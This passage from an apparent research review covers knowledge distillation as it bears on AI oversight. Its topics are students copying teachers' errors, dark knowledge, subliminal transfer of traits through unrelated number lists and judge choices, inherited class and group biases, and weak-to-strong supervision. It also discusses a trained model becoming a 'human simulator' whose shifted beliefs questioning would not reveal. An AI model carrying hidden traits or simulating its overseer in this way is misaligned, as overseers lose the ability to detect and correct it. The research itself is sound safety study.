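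### When fidelity helps and when it carries errors

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* repeated the comparison with students that had less data than their teachers. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, a student scored 35% when trained on true labels and 61% when trained on the teacher's outputs. With the full set, the advantage shrank to 2 points. The students that gained most in accuracy also had the largest increases in agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. This qualifies the earlier finding that fidelity and accuracy need not go together. The difference makes sense because a student with little data has much to gain from a teacher that had plenty, just as a single network has something to gain from an ensemble.

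By contrast, students with more data than their teachers levelled off just above the teachers' accuracy, and students trained on true labels overtook them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) similarly finds that, given enough data or compute, distillation can't achieve a lower loss than ordinary supervised training. Overseers of very capable models are closer to this second case. Once a model could outperform its teacher, training it on plentiful labels from the teacher tends to keep it near the teacher's level.

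Mason-Williams and colleagues compared students with control models and showed that the amount of copying depends heavily on what information the teacher's outputs contain. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their first teachers classified 99.98% of the training images correctly. The teachers' outputs on those images were almost the same as the true labels, and distillation raised students' agreement with the teachers' wrong test answers by only about 0.2 percentage points over the best control.

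The team then trained new teachers on randomly altered images. These teachers scored higher on the test set, at 64% instead of 61%, but got only 84% of the training images right. With these teachers, distillation raised agreement on the teachers' errors by about 12 points, far more than it raised agreement on their correct answers. Part of that difference arises because models that are right already tend to agree, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. The 12 points still reflect copied errors, and they appeared once the teacher's outputs on the training data were sometimes wrong. A model trained on an overseer's mistaken labels could copy those mistakes in the same way. In some of these experiments, the imbalance towards the teacher's errors was also larger for students with more capacity.

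### Language models

Language models add a complication, because the students have usually learnt a great deal before distillation begins. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* studied students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After learning from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, small students gave the same final answer as the teacher on up to 89.1% of one set of arithmetic word problems and 94.5% of another. These problems are easy for such models, so much of the agreement could come from both being right. The experiments had no independent teacher as a control.

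Larger students agreed less with their teachers. On the second set of problems, students that agreed more with their teachers also tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.63. Larger students are more capable at the task to begin with and rely less on the teacher's answers. Strong students of weaker supervisors also fail to fit some of their supervisors' errors. But the training made only three or four passes over the data and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so longer training might have brought the large students closer to their teachers.

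A student can also match its teacher's final answers while writing very different text. If a student picked the teacher's next token 99% of the time and its mismatches were independent, it would reproduce a whole 200-token answer only 13% of the time. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) therefore measures fidelity on complete responses. It treats distillation as a process that introduces its own systematic distortions, however strong the teacher is.

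Some newer methods have the student write answers and use the teacher to score them token by token. *ResOPD* (2026) measures how improbable the student's text is under the teacher's predictions. On mathematics problems, the figure started at about 0.46 nats per token, a typical token probability of 63%. Under the paper's own method it fell steadily to 0.36 nats, or 70%, over 192 training steps, while a rival method levelled off at around 0.385. The figure is not a pure measure of copying, because text can also become more probable when the student uses more common phrasings. Still, students of the same teacher ended up matching it more or less closely depending on the training method.

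A student that copies its teacher imperfectly may still keep the teacher's faults or lose its strengths. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers too readily assume that a student that matches its teacher's score also has the teacher's other abilities. Training constrains only the outputs it compares, on the inputs it uses. Other behaviors, such as declining to answer when unsure or citing the right evidence, may or may not carry over to the student.

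Wang gives the example of a test for distilled code models that rewrites programs without changing what they do. It showed that student and teacher behaved differently in up to 62% of cases, a difference that accuracy alone had missed. Wang proposes that developers publish which abilities they checked, which the student lost and why the loss is acceptable, and grants that some of a teacher's behaviour is not worth keeping. For oversight, the worry is that a student could keep its overseer's confident mistakes but lose the overseer's readiness to say "I don't know".

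### What better copying would do

Suppose that training improved until the student matched its teacher perfectly. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, work out what would remain. They write t₀ for the truth, t for the teacher's output and s for the student's, and they define each error as half the average squared difference. The student's true error then splits into three parts:

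true error = imitation error + teacher's error + average of (t₀ − t)(t − s)

Let the truth be 10 and the teacher's output 8, so that the teacher's error is 2:

| Student's output | Imitation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The students at 9 and 7 are equally inaccurate copies of the teacher, but one errs towards the truth and the other away from it. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has the same error as the teacher. In the shallow networks that Hara and Hino analyse, the truth depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. Strengthening that factor increases the student's error relative to the truth but doesn't change its training or its imitation error. A developer who tracks only the imitation error would therefore see the same curve however much the teacher was missing.

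The experiments give little reason to think that the gap between student and teacher is permanent. On MNIST, enough data nearly closed it. On CIFAR-100, a solution that matched the teacher existed, and training reached it from a favourable starting point. In the two-direction example, the student recovers the teacher's weak pattern if it trains for longer. If a model fails to repeat its overseer's mistakes for reasons like these, more labels or a better optimiser could make it repeat them, and its accuracy would fall while its training loss improved.

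The student's starting point may matter most for oversight. A student with random weights starts far from its teacher, and even 5,000 passes through the data did not bring it close. A language model trained on human writing already has much of what it needs to predict a human overseer. If that puts it near the human simulator, as the blended weights put the student near its teacher, ordinary training could be enough to turn it into one.

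## What a teacher's outputs carry besides the answer

A teacher's list of probabilities contains more information than its top answer, so a student trained on the list can copy the teacher more closely. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. An image classifier that recognises the car still gives "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. A student trained on these probabilities can learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone. Researchers call this extra information dark knowledge.

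A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Both have the hard label "2", but the small probabilities show which one looks more like a 3.

### Temperature

Probabilities this small have almost no effect on the training loss, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them by raising the temperature T, which divides the raw score z(i) behind each answer's probability:

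p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Normally T is 1. Suppose the teacher's raw scores for the BMW photograph are 8, 2 and −4:

| Answer | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 0.9975 | 0.786 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.175 |
| Carrot | −4 | 0.000006 | 0.039 |

Raising the temperature keeps the answers in the same order but makes the wrong ones matter more to the student's loss. A student that matched the teacher on "BMW" but swapped the probabilities of the other two answers would add only 0.015 to its loss at T = 1, compared with 0.20 at T = 4. The student trains at the higher temperature and uses T = 1 afterwards.

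At very high temperatures, training comes close to matching the teacher's raw scores, including very low ones that may be mostly noise. In the digit experiments, students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests a small student gains from ignoring the lowest scores.

Dark knowledge can teach a student about cases missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from one student's training images, and it still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes came from scoring "3" too low on all images. When they raised that score by a constant, the student got 98.6% of the threes right, though they chose the constant using the test set, so that figure is somewhat inflated. The student had learnt what a 3 looks like from the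 small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

That teacher was nearly always right about threes, but a teacher with a mistaken idea of them could presumably pass it on the same way. Leaving an overseer's weak subjects out of the training data may therefore not be enough to stop the student from learning the overseer's errors about them.

### Votes and confidence ratings

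People can supply soft labels too. If seven of ten people say the diamond is in the vault, the label is 0.7, and one person who feels 70% sure gives the same label. The argument that follows is based on reasoning about the mechanism, not on an experimental result.

Suppose a scene is so dark that the labellers' votes split five to five. The student that best fits these votes gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and learns nothing false. A single labeller would have had to guess, and the student would have been trained on that guess. People's doubt here rises with the difficulty of the question, so soft labels help recover the truth by giving unreliable answers little weight.

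But people also doubt things for bad reasons. Suppose they distrust any scene with a reflection in the lens, although reflections have nothing to do with theft. When the diamond is in place, nine in ten say "yes" to an ordinary scene, but only six in ten say "yes" to one with a reflection. The majority says "yes" in both cases, so hard majority-vote labels would hide the misconception. With soft labels, the student minimizes its loss by lowering its predicted probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 whenever it detects a reflection, so it learns the judges' misconception.

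Soft labels preserve the view of a well-informed minority that a majority vote would erase. If four people in ten spot a fake, a label of 0.4 for "fake" keeps that possibility open. But if the fake convinces all ten, the label for "fake" is 0, and collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of the shared mistake. Developers can't tell useful doubt from misplaced doubt from the votes alone. They would have to check some of the disputed items against answers known to be right.

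### Learning a preference from numbers

In all these cases, the extra information is about the question the teacher was answering. But in subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026).

In the original subliminal learning experiment, researchers gave a language model a system prompt, an instruction placed before every input, saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked this teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. They trained a student, a copy of the original model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.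 Hadley and Gultepe note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that the original team also searched the teachers' outputs for the hidden trait, for example by asking other language models to judge them, and found no sign of it.

A student often picks up only a rough version of its teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested 30 traits in each of several categories, and in 75% of cases some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The student may also learn the subject of the teacher's trait without the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) asked students which animal they loved. Students of a cat-loving teacher named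 a cat in 42% of answers and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. With the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect also weakens or disappears if the system prompt at test time differs from the one used in the student's training.

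### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how a trait could travel this way. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core in a few steps. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and some training then changes the teacher's weights by an amount Δ. As long as Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. One step of training to close this gap changes the student's weights in the direction

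JᵀJΔ

To see whether this step takes the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. It leads towards the teacher whenever Δ has any effect on the outputs.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical models with two weights, and training the teacher to prefer owls raises its weights by 1 and 2. If a model's output on number prompts is the sum of its weights, the teacher's output is now 3 higher than the student's. Training the student to match that output raises both of its weights equally, which moves it towards the teacher's preference for owls even though its training data never mentions them. But if the number output depends only on the first weight, this training doesn't change the second, and the student doesn't acquire any preference stored there.

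This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from different weights. Its weights serve different functions from the teacher's, and the difference between their outputs mostly reflects their different starting points.

A version of the experiment with handwritten digits matches the theorem closely. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs, using only random noise as input. It then classifies real digits far better than chance, despite never having seen a digit or a label. In Zhang and Chen's runs, students became nearly as accurate as their teachers. Li and colleagues call shared initial weights a strict prerequisite in this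 setting.

The theorem covers only the first step of training. Zhang and Chen found that as the teacher moves further from the shared starting point, the student at first learns more from it and then less. How much the student learns also depends on which outputs it copies. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and clothing, then taught one copy to confuse trousers with sandals. A second copy learnt only from the first copy's answers about digits. When the network was narrow and simple, the second copy confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as the first. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion.

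### Failed transfers between models

The theorem shows that a shared start is enough to pull the student towards its teacher, but not that it is necessary. The case for necessity came from experiments in which transfer failed. In the original study, the owl preference did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same pattern with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated questions. Training on these answers improved a student from the same base model from 27% to 44% at counting, or to 60% when the team restricted training to certain layers of both models. Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training took it to 81%.

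Hadley and Gultepe (August 2026) offer an explanation for why teacher and student must share their initial weights. They argue that the link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of the weights, with no meaning behind it, so a student can connect the numbers to owls only if its own weights contain the same accident. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model, whereas the noise should have masked it if the link depended on meaningful associations.

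This is good evidence that accidental links contribute to the effect. But teacher and student had the same weights in every run, so the experiment can't show what happens when their weights differ.

### Transfer without a shared start

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) tested that directly using Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open language models. Some Pythia models have the same initial weights but were trained on the text in different orders. Three others were supposed to have different initial weights, but the team found that the released versions did not, and trained new ones.

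Each teacher learnt to favour an animal and then wrote 10,000 number lists. The team measured how likely a student was to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with the teacher's animal. Control students learnt from numbers written by a model without the preference. The table shows how many students ended up with a higher probability than every control, and how much those students gained over their own matched controls, in percentage points:

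| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
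| OLMo: different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred in every row, far more often than chance would explain. When Pythia models differed in both respects, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would produce more than 586 only one time in twenty. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start. In OLMo, sharing the training text was associated with more transfer than sharing the initial weights, so a shared start isn't always the most important thing to share either.

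Transfer between different models was usually much weaker, though. The medians overstate this transfer because they exclude students that did not beat the controls. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

Tang and colleagues then asked what in the numbers carried the preference. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, and replaced every number in an ordinary model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. This preserved the teacher's bias towards certain numbers but removed any dependence on the prompt or on the other numbers. Within the same model, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. When the team reassigned the same frequencies to different numbers, transfer fell close to the control level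 in five of six comparisons.

The Pythia figures need some care because those teachers wrote barely more than one number per list, so their lists had little structure to lose, while the artificial lists had about ten numbers each. For teachers that wrote longer lists, the artificial lists kept only 11% of the transfer in the finished Pythia model. In larger chat models, earlier teams found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's replies removed most of the effect. Simple frequencies can therefore carry a preference, but often only a small part of it.

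These results contradict the general claim that teacher and student need the same initial weights, but not Hadley and Gultepe's explanation of why transfer within one model is so strong. Shared accidents may produce most of the effect, while separately trained models share fewer associations, perhaps because they learnt from similar text. The results also don't overturn the failures with GPT-4.1 and Nemotron, which are much larger than the models in the table and were trained to follow instructions. In November 2026, Amjith and colleagues still described a shared base model as a requirement.

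### What probabilities add

Soft labels, meaning the teacher's probabilities for each next token, make transfer between models easier. In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities on it. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model transmitted more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

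Much of this may be ordinary dark knowledge. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher still assigned a probability to the word "bear" at every position. Words related to the animal appeared in the teacher's top ten over a hundred times as often as in the untrained model's. When the team removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, almost nothing transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

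Probabilities also matter within one model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, which no student could have learnt to do from its earlier training. When students learnt to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, their predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs. Students that saw only the words the teacher had written learnt the answer format, but their predictions explained none of the variation.

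### Human overseers and model judges

The theorem doesn't apply to human labels, because a person and a model share no weights. The cross-model results don't extend to people either, since the teacher and student in those experiments were both language models that split text into tokens in similar ways. A person's labels can reveal more than the person intends, as the votes about reflections do, but subliminal learning is not evidence that a model will pick up a labeller's taste in animals.

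The risk is more realistic when the overseer is itself a model, because developers may use a judge built from the same base model as the student. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote number lists, and a copy of the same model, prompted to love an animal, chose between them. The judge wrote nothing that the student saw. Its choice was whichever list the animal prompt made more probable, compared with a neutral prompt. The researchers trained one student on these choices and another on the same choices reversed. The first gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second on 96% of questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

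That method uses the judge's internal probabilities. Magistrali and colleagues also tried asking the judge which of two lists it preferred, which is closer to how developers normally use a judge. The figures fell to 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, and the preference no longer transferred in the expected direction.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, moved the experiment to reinforcement learning, in which the student writes several attempts and training favours those that the judge scores highly. Each attempt was a string of numbers or invented syllables, and its score was the probability the judge gave it. With a judge built from the student's own base model, they found transfer in 18 of 48 set-ups. The effects were small, and the animal students named in their own answers shifted in only two set-ups. The transfer disappeared when they removed only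 the part of the score on which two judges with different favourite animals disagreed.

Kim and Choi also tested judges from another model family in 46 set-ups and larger judges in 16, and detected no transfer in any of them. Some of the larger judges belonged to the student's own family, so transfer may require the judge and student to be very closely related. The unrelated judges' scores did reflect their favourite animals, but these judges favoured different strings, which did not push this student towards the animal.

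A student that changes in this way has shifted its own preferences and is not simulating its judge. If subliminal learning can shift beliefs too, a direct translator would honestly report the shifted beliefs, so questioning the student would not reveal the problem. Choosing a judge with a different base model should remove most of this risk, but it would not help with misconceptions that both models learnt from the same human writing.

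## Which teacher biases students inherit

A teacher's mistakes usually cluster. A person might judge ordinary vault scenes well but go wrong whenever there is a reflection in the lens. A student can pick up such a weak spot even as its average accuracy improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test scenes have a reflection, and compare a student that learns from true labels with one that learns from the overseer's probabilities:

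| Test scenes | Trained on true labels | Trained on the overseer's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 720 right (80%) | 774 right (86%) |
| 100 with a reflection | 60 right (60%) | 30 right (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 780 right (78%) | 804 right (80.4%) |

The overseer's student gains 2.4 points overall, while its accuracy on reflections halves.

### Rare classes

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled image classifiers with identical networks trained only on true labels. On ImageNet, with ResNet-34 as both teacher and student, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the student's ten worst classes by 2.6 points.

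On the ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, distillation raised both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst class. The team then removed training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation still raised average accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on the worst ten classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. In a separate run, they used the student as the teacher for a second student, and accuracy on the worst ten classes dropped to zero.

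The damage seems to depend on whether the teacher has managed to learn the class. Rarity alone didn't cause it, because with the same imbalance in CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, accuracy on the worst class improved by 4.4 points. Lukasik and colleagues measured the teacher's margin, which is its probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other. They sorted the unbalanced CIFAR-100 classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy, and in five of the groups the average margin was negative, so the teacher was often confidently wrong. The students were generally even less accurate on those groups, having taken on much of the teacher's misplaced confidence and made it worse. But these are averages for whole groups, so they don't distinguish wrong answers copied from the teacher from new ones.

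The team also found that distillation affected groups of people unevenly. Using the Adult dataset of census records, they trained a teacher made of 500 decision trees to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000, then distilled it into a single tree. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, rose from 76.2% to 79.3%, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points for low-earning Asian and Pacific Islander men and by 2.4 points for high-earning Black women.

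But high-earning Asian and Pacific Islander men gained 19.6 points. High earners as a whole gained 7.4 points and low earners lost 1.2, so part of the change came from the student classifying more people as high earners. Some groups were also so small that a 67-point drop, for high-earning Native American women, could come from as few as two people.

### Trusting the teacher less

Ordinary distillation often combines the teacher's probabilities with the true labels:

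loss = (1 − α) × loss against the true label + α × loss against the teacher

The weight α is normally the same for every example, but Lukasik and colleagues gave each class its own weight, based on the teacher's performance on labelled images they had set aside. The weight is the teacher's average probability for the true class minus its average probability for each of the other classes, or zero if that is negative. With 100 classes, a class to which the teacher correctly gives an average probability of 0.90 has a weight of about 0.90. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the weight is 0.04, and the student learns that class almost entirely from true labels.

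| Training on unbalanced CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 43.2% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary distillation | 45.4% | 0.9% |
| Distillation with a weight for each class | 48.6% | 4.2% |

On ImageNet, adjusting the weights recovered most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on the worst ten classes was 23.6% with true labels, 22.0% with ordinary distillation and 23.2% with the adjusted weights. A later method, from *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (Kim, 2025), corrects the teacher's tendency to favour common classes and gives rare ones equal influence on the training loss. It improved both overall and rare-class accuracy.

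Giving the student more examples from a weak class is not enough if the teacher still labels them badly. *FERD* (2025) examined students trained on equal numbers of synthetic images from each class, and their accuracy still varied across classes along with the teacher's.

When applied to oversight, Lukasik and colleagues' remedy has the drawback of needing correct answers, both to find where the overseer is unreliable and to replace the overseer's labels there.

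### When the teacher is the fairer model

Students can inherit a teacher's strengths on particular groups as well. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, compared accuracy class by class on ImageNet, after adjusting for each model's overall accuracy. They counted the classes, out of 1,000, on which a distilled student differed significantly from the teacher and from a student trained without one:

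| Distillation temperature | Classes that differ from the undistilled student | Classes that differ from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 |
| 10 | 408 | 86 |

About 50 classes would pass this test by chance, so at a temperature of 10 the student's pattern of strong and weak classes was close to the teacher's. Higher temperatures expose more of the relative probabilities the teacher gives to incorrect classes, and the student evidently inherits the teacher's class biases along with them.

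Distillation made the student fairer when the teacher was fairer than the student would otherwise have been. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained models to detect toxic posts and measured the equalized odds difference, which is the largest gap between groups in either the share of toxic posts caught or the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged. Across racial groups, the gap was 1.1 points for the teacher, 6.4 for a student trained alone and 3.0 for a student distilled at a temperature of 9.

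*Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) audited another model on the Adult data and found that distillation widened the same kind of gap between racial groups, from 43 to 49 points, but narrowed it between the sexes, from 9.3 to 8.0 points. The racial figures may be noisy because the audit covered 2,000 people and some racial groups had as few as 20 members.

### Students of a corrected teacher

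If developers train a teacher to stop relying on a misleading clue, its students may still rely on it. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested this with standard training and eight debiasing methods, on two image tasks and two language tasks. In one image task, models distinguish land birds from water birds, and the misleading clue is the background. A model that has learnt to look for water does well on familiar photographs but fails on a water bird in a forest. In one language task, models decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the misleading clue is how many words the questions share.

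Students of the largest teachers agreed with their teacher more on familiar data than on shifted data, where the clue no longer works and they often diverged widely. The smallest students showed the reverse. Students were also less accurate than their teachers on both kinds of data. A bigger teacher didn't reliably help. With the smallest students and no debiasing, using the next larger teacher widened the gap between familiar and shifted performance from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

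Cheng and colleagues also compared distilled students with models of the same size trained without a teacher. Distillation improved performance on familiar data but hardly changed it on shifted data, so the students appeared to rely more on the clue. They suggest that a student may amplify whatever bias remains in its teacher after debiasing.

The low agreement also points to another cause. A student that fails on shifted data while disagreeing with its teacher is making at least some mistakes of its own, perhaps because the training data let it take the shortcut its teacher had learnt to avoid. Some students were right on shifted examples that their teachers got wrong.

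The fixes that Cheng and colleagues tried support this reading. The gap between performance on familiar and shifted data differed between teachers and students by 12.7 points on average. Better training data, such as sets with equal numbers from each group, cut this difference to 8.2 points. Distilling through a series of gradually smaller models cut it to 9.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights cut it only to 11.5.

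### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

Those fixes still train the student to match its teacher. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) uses the teacher differently. In its setup, developers have labelled examples from one setting and unlabelled examples from another, where the student will work. In the usual approach, which the paper calls soft matching, the teacher learns from the labelled examples and predicts answers for the unlabelled ones, and the student learns to reproduce those predictions. Any distortion the teacher introduces as it learns becomes part of the student's target, and more unlabelled examples only make the student reproduce it more exactly.

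Their alternative works in rounds:

1. Run the current student on the labelled examples and subtract the true label from each prediction. The difference is the residual.
2. Train the teacher to predict these residuals from the inputs.
3. Use the teacher to estimate the student's residuals on the unlabelled examples.
4. Subtract some fraction of each estimate from the student's prediction, and fit the student to the corrected values.
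5. Repeat until the student stops changing.

Suppose the true answer is 10 and the teacher always predicts half of whatever it has learnt. Soft matching leaves the student at 5. With the new method, if the student starts at 0 and each round subtracts the full estimate, it does much better:

| Round | Student's prediction | True residual | Teacher's estimate | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
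| 1 | 0 | −10 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 8.75 |

The student keeps approaching 10 because the teacher's distortion now applies to an error that shrinks each time. The method can therefore correct for a teacher that understates a pattern, but not for one that misses it completely. If the teacher estimated a residual of zero for every scene with a reflection, the student's errors on those scenes would never change.

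Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference can be as large as the example suggests. In their proof, the teacher uses kernel ridge regression, a smoothing method with a penalty that shrinks predictions towards zero. They construct problems in which the error of soft matching stays above a fixed level, no matter how many labelled examples there are or how developers tune the student. On the same problems, their method's error falls towards zero at the fastest rate any method could achieve, up to a constant factor. In one case where the labelled and unlabelled settings match, a thousand times as much data cuts the squared error about a hundredfold.

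The experimenters also tested the new method on photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The teacher learnt from clear, labelled images. The student had to classify pixelated or distorted images, and it trained on these using only what the teacher provided, without true labels. To give the teacher a strong bias, the experimenters forced all its information through a layer of four units. Soft matching did slightly better when the corruption was mild, but the new method overtook it as the corruption increased. In the distortion test, the new method's advantage was much larger with the four-unit teacher than with a less biased one. Soft matching can therefore still be worth using with a biased teacher, particularly if new inputs resemble the labelled ones.

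### Language models

Measurements on language models show that distillation changes some behaviours far more than others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a teacher trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic output in 20.3% of cases, compared with 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models, while stereotyping was 10.5% compared with 4.9%. This comparison leaves out the teacher, so the students may have inherited the stereotypes or developed them during training.

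Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason for this unevenness in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*: the distillation text may contain few examples that bear on truthfulness or ethics, so the student gets little training in either.

*Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proposes a way to correct a biased teacher when developers can check answers to some prompts but not to the ones that matter. The method takes a partial answer to a checkable prompt and two candidate next tokens, one from the teacher and one from the student. It completes the answer with one of them and uses the reward for the result to adjust a separate copy of the teacher. The student then learns to match the adjusted copy on the uncheckable prompts.

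Their main example is a model that judges eight prompts with "yes" or "no". The student is too simple to tell apart the prompts within each group of four, so it has one probability of "yes" per group. The teacher favours the right verdict on seven prompts and leans only slightly towards the wrong one on the eighth. Even so, copying it directly gives a noticeably worse student:

| | "Yes" is right for | Best possible student | Student that copies the teacher |
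|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 3 of 4 prompts | 62% "yes" | 58% "yes" |
| Second group | 2 of 4 prompts | 50% "yes" | 57% "yes" |

Direct copying nearly erases the difference between the groups. Hu and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible student, but they did not test it on actual language models. In the proof, they assume that a single set of adjustments corrects the teacher on both kinds of prompt, and that the checkable prompts contain enough information to find it.

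That assumption removes the difficulty in the SmartVault example, where rewards on checkable questions can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator. Hu and colleagues allow for an imperfect match between the two kinds of prompt, but their guarantee weakens as answers get longer. With plausible settings, an error of 0.01 in the log-probability of each token could add 0.4 to the possible shortfall on a 200-token answer, on a reward scale of 0 to 1.

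### Testing where the overseer is weak

Suppose an overseer has a blind spot that covers 1% of questions. A student that copies the blind spot completely loses at most one percentage point of average accuracy, and a small gain elsewhere would hide that loss. A random test of 1,000 questions would include only about ten from the blind spot, too few to measure accuracy there to within 15 points. A test of 200 questions chosen from the blind spot would measure it with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

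Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) prove in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* that a strong student can also fail to improve on a weak teacher when a minority group's share of the teacher's training data differs from its share of the examples the teacher labels.

Low accuracy on a group doesn't show that a student is imitating its overseer, since the student can also make errors of its own. If the student shares many more errors with the overseer than a control model does, the obvious remedy is better labels for that group. If most of its errors are ones the overseer doesn't make, the cause is more likely to be a shortcut in the training data or a lack of capacity.

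All of this requires developers to know which groups to test. Lukasik and colleagues could find the weak classes because every image had a true label. An overseer's blind spot may stay hidden until someone with more knowledge or time checks the overseer's answers.

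## Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

Most of the students so far were no more capable than their teachers. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied the reverse case by putting a small language model in the overseer's place. For each task they:

1. trained a small pretrained model on true labels from half of the data, which made it the weak supervisor;
2. used the supervisor to label the other half;
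3. trained a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels alone;
4. trained another copy of the larger model on true labels, to estimate the best score the student could have reached.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The score from the last step is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

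PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

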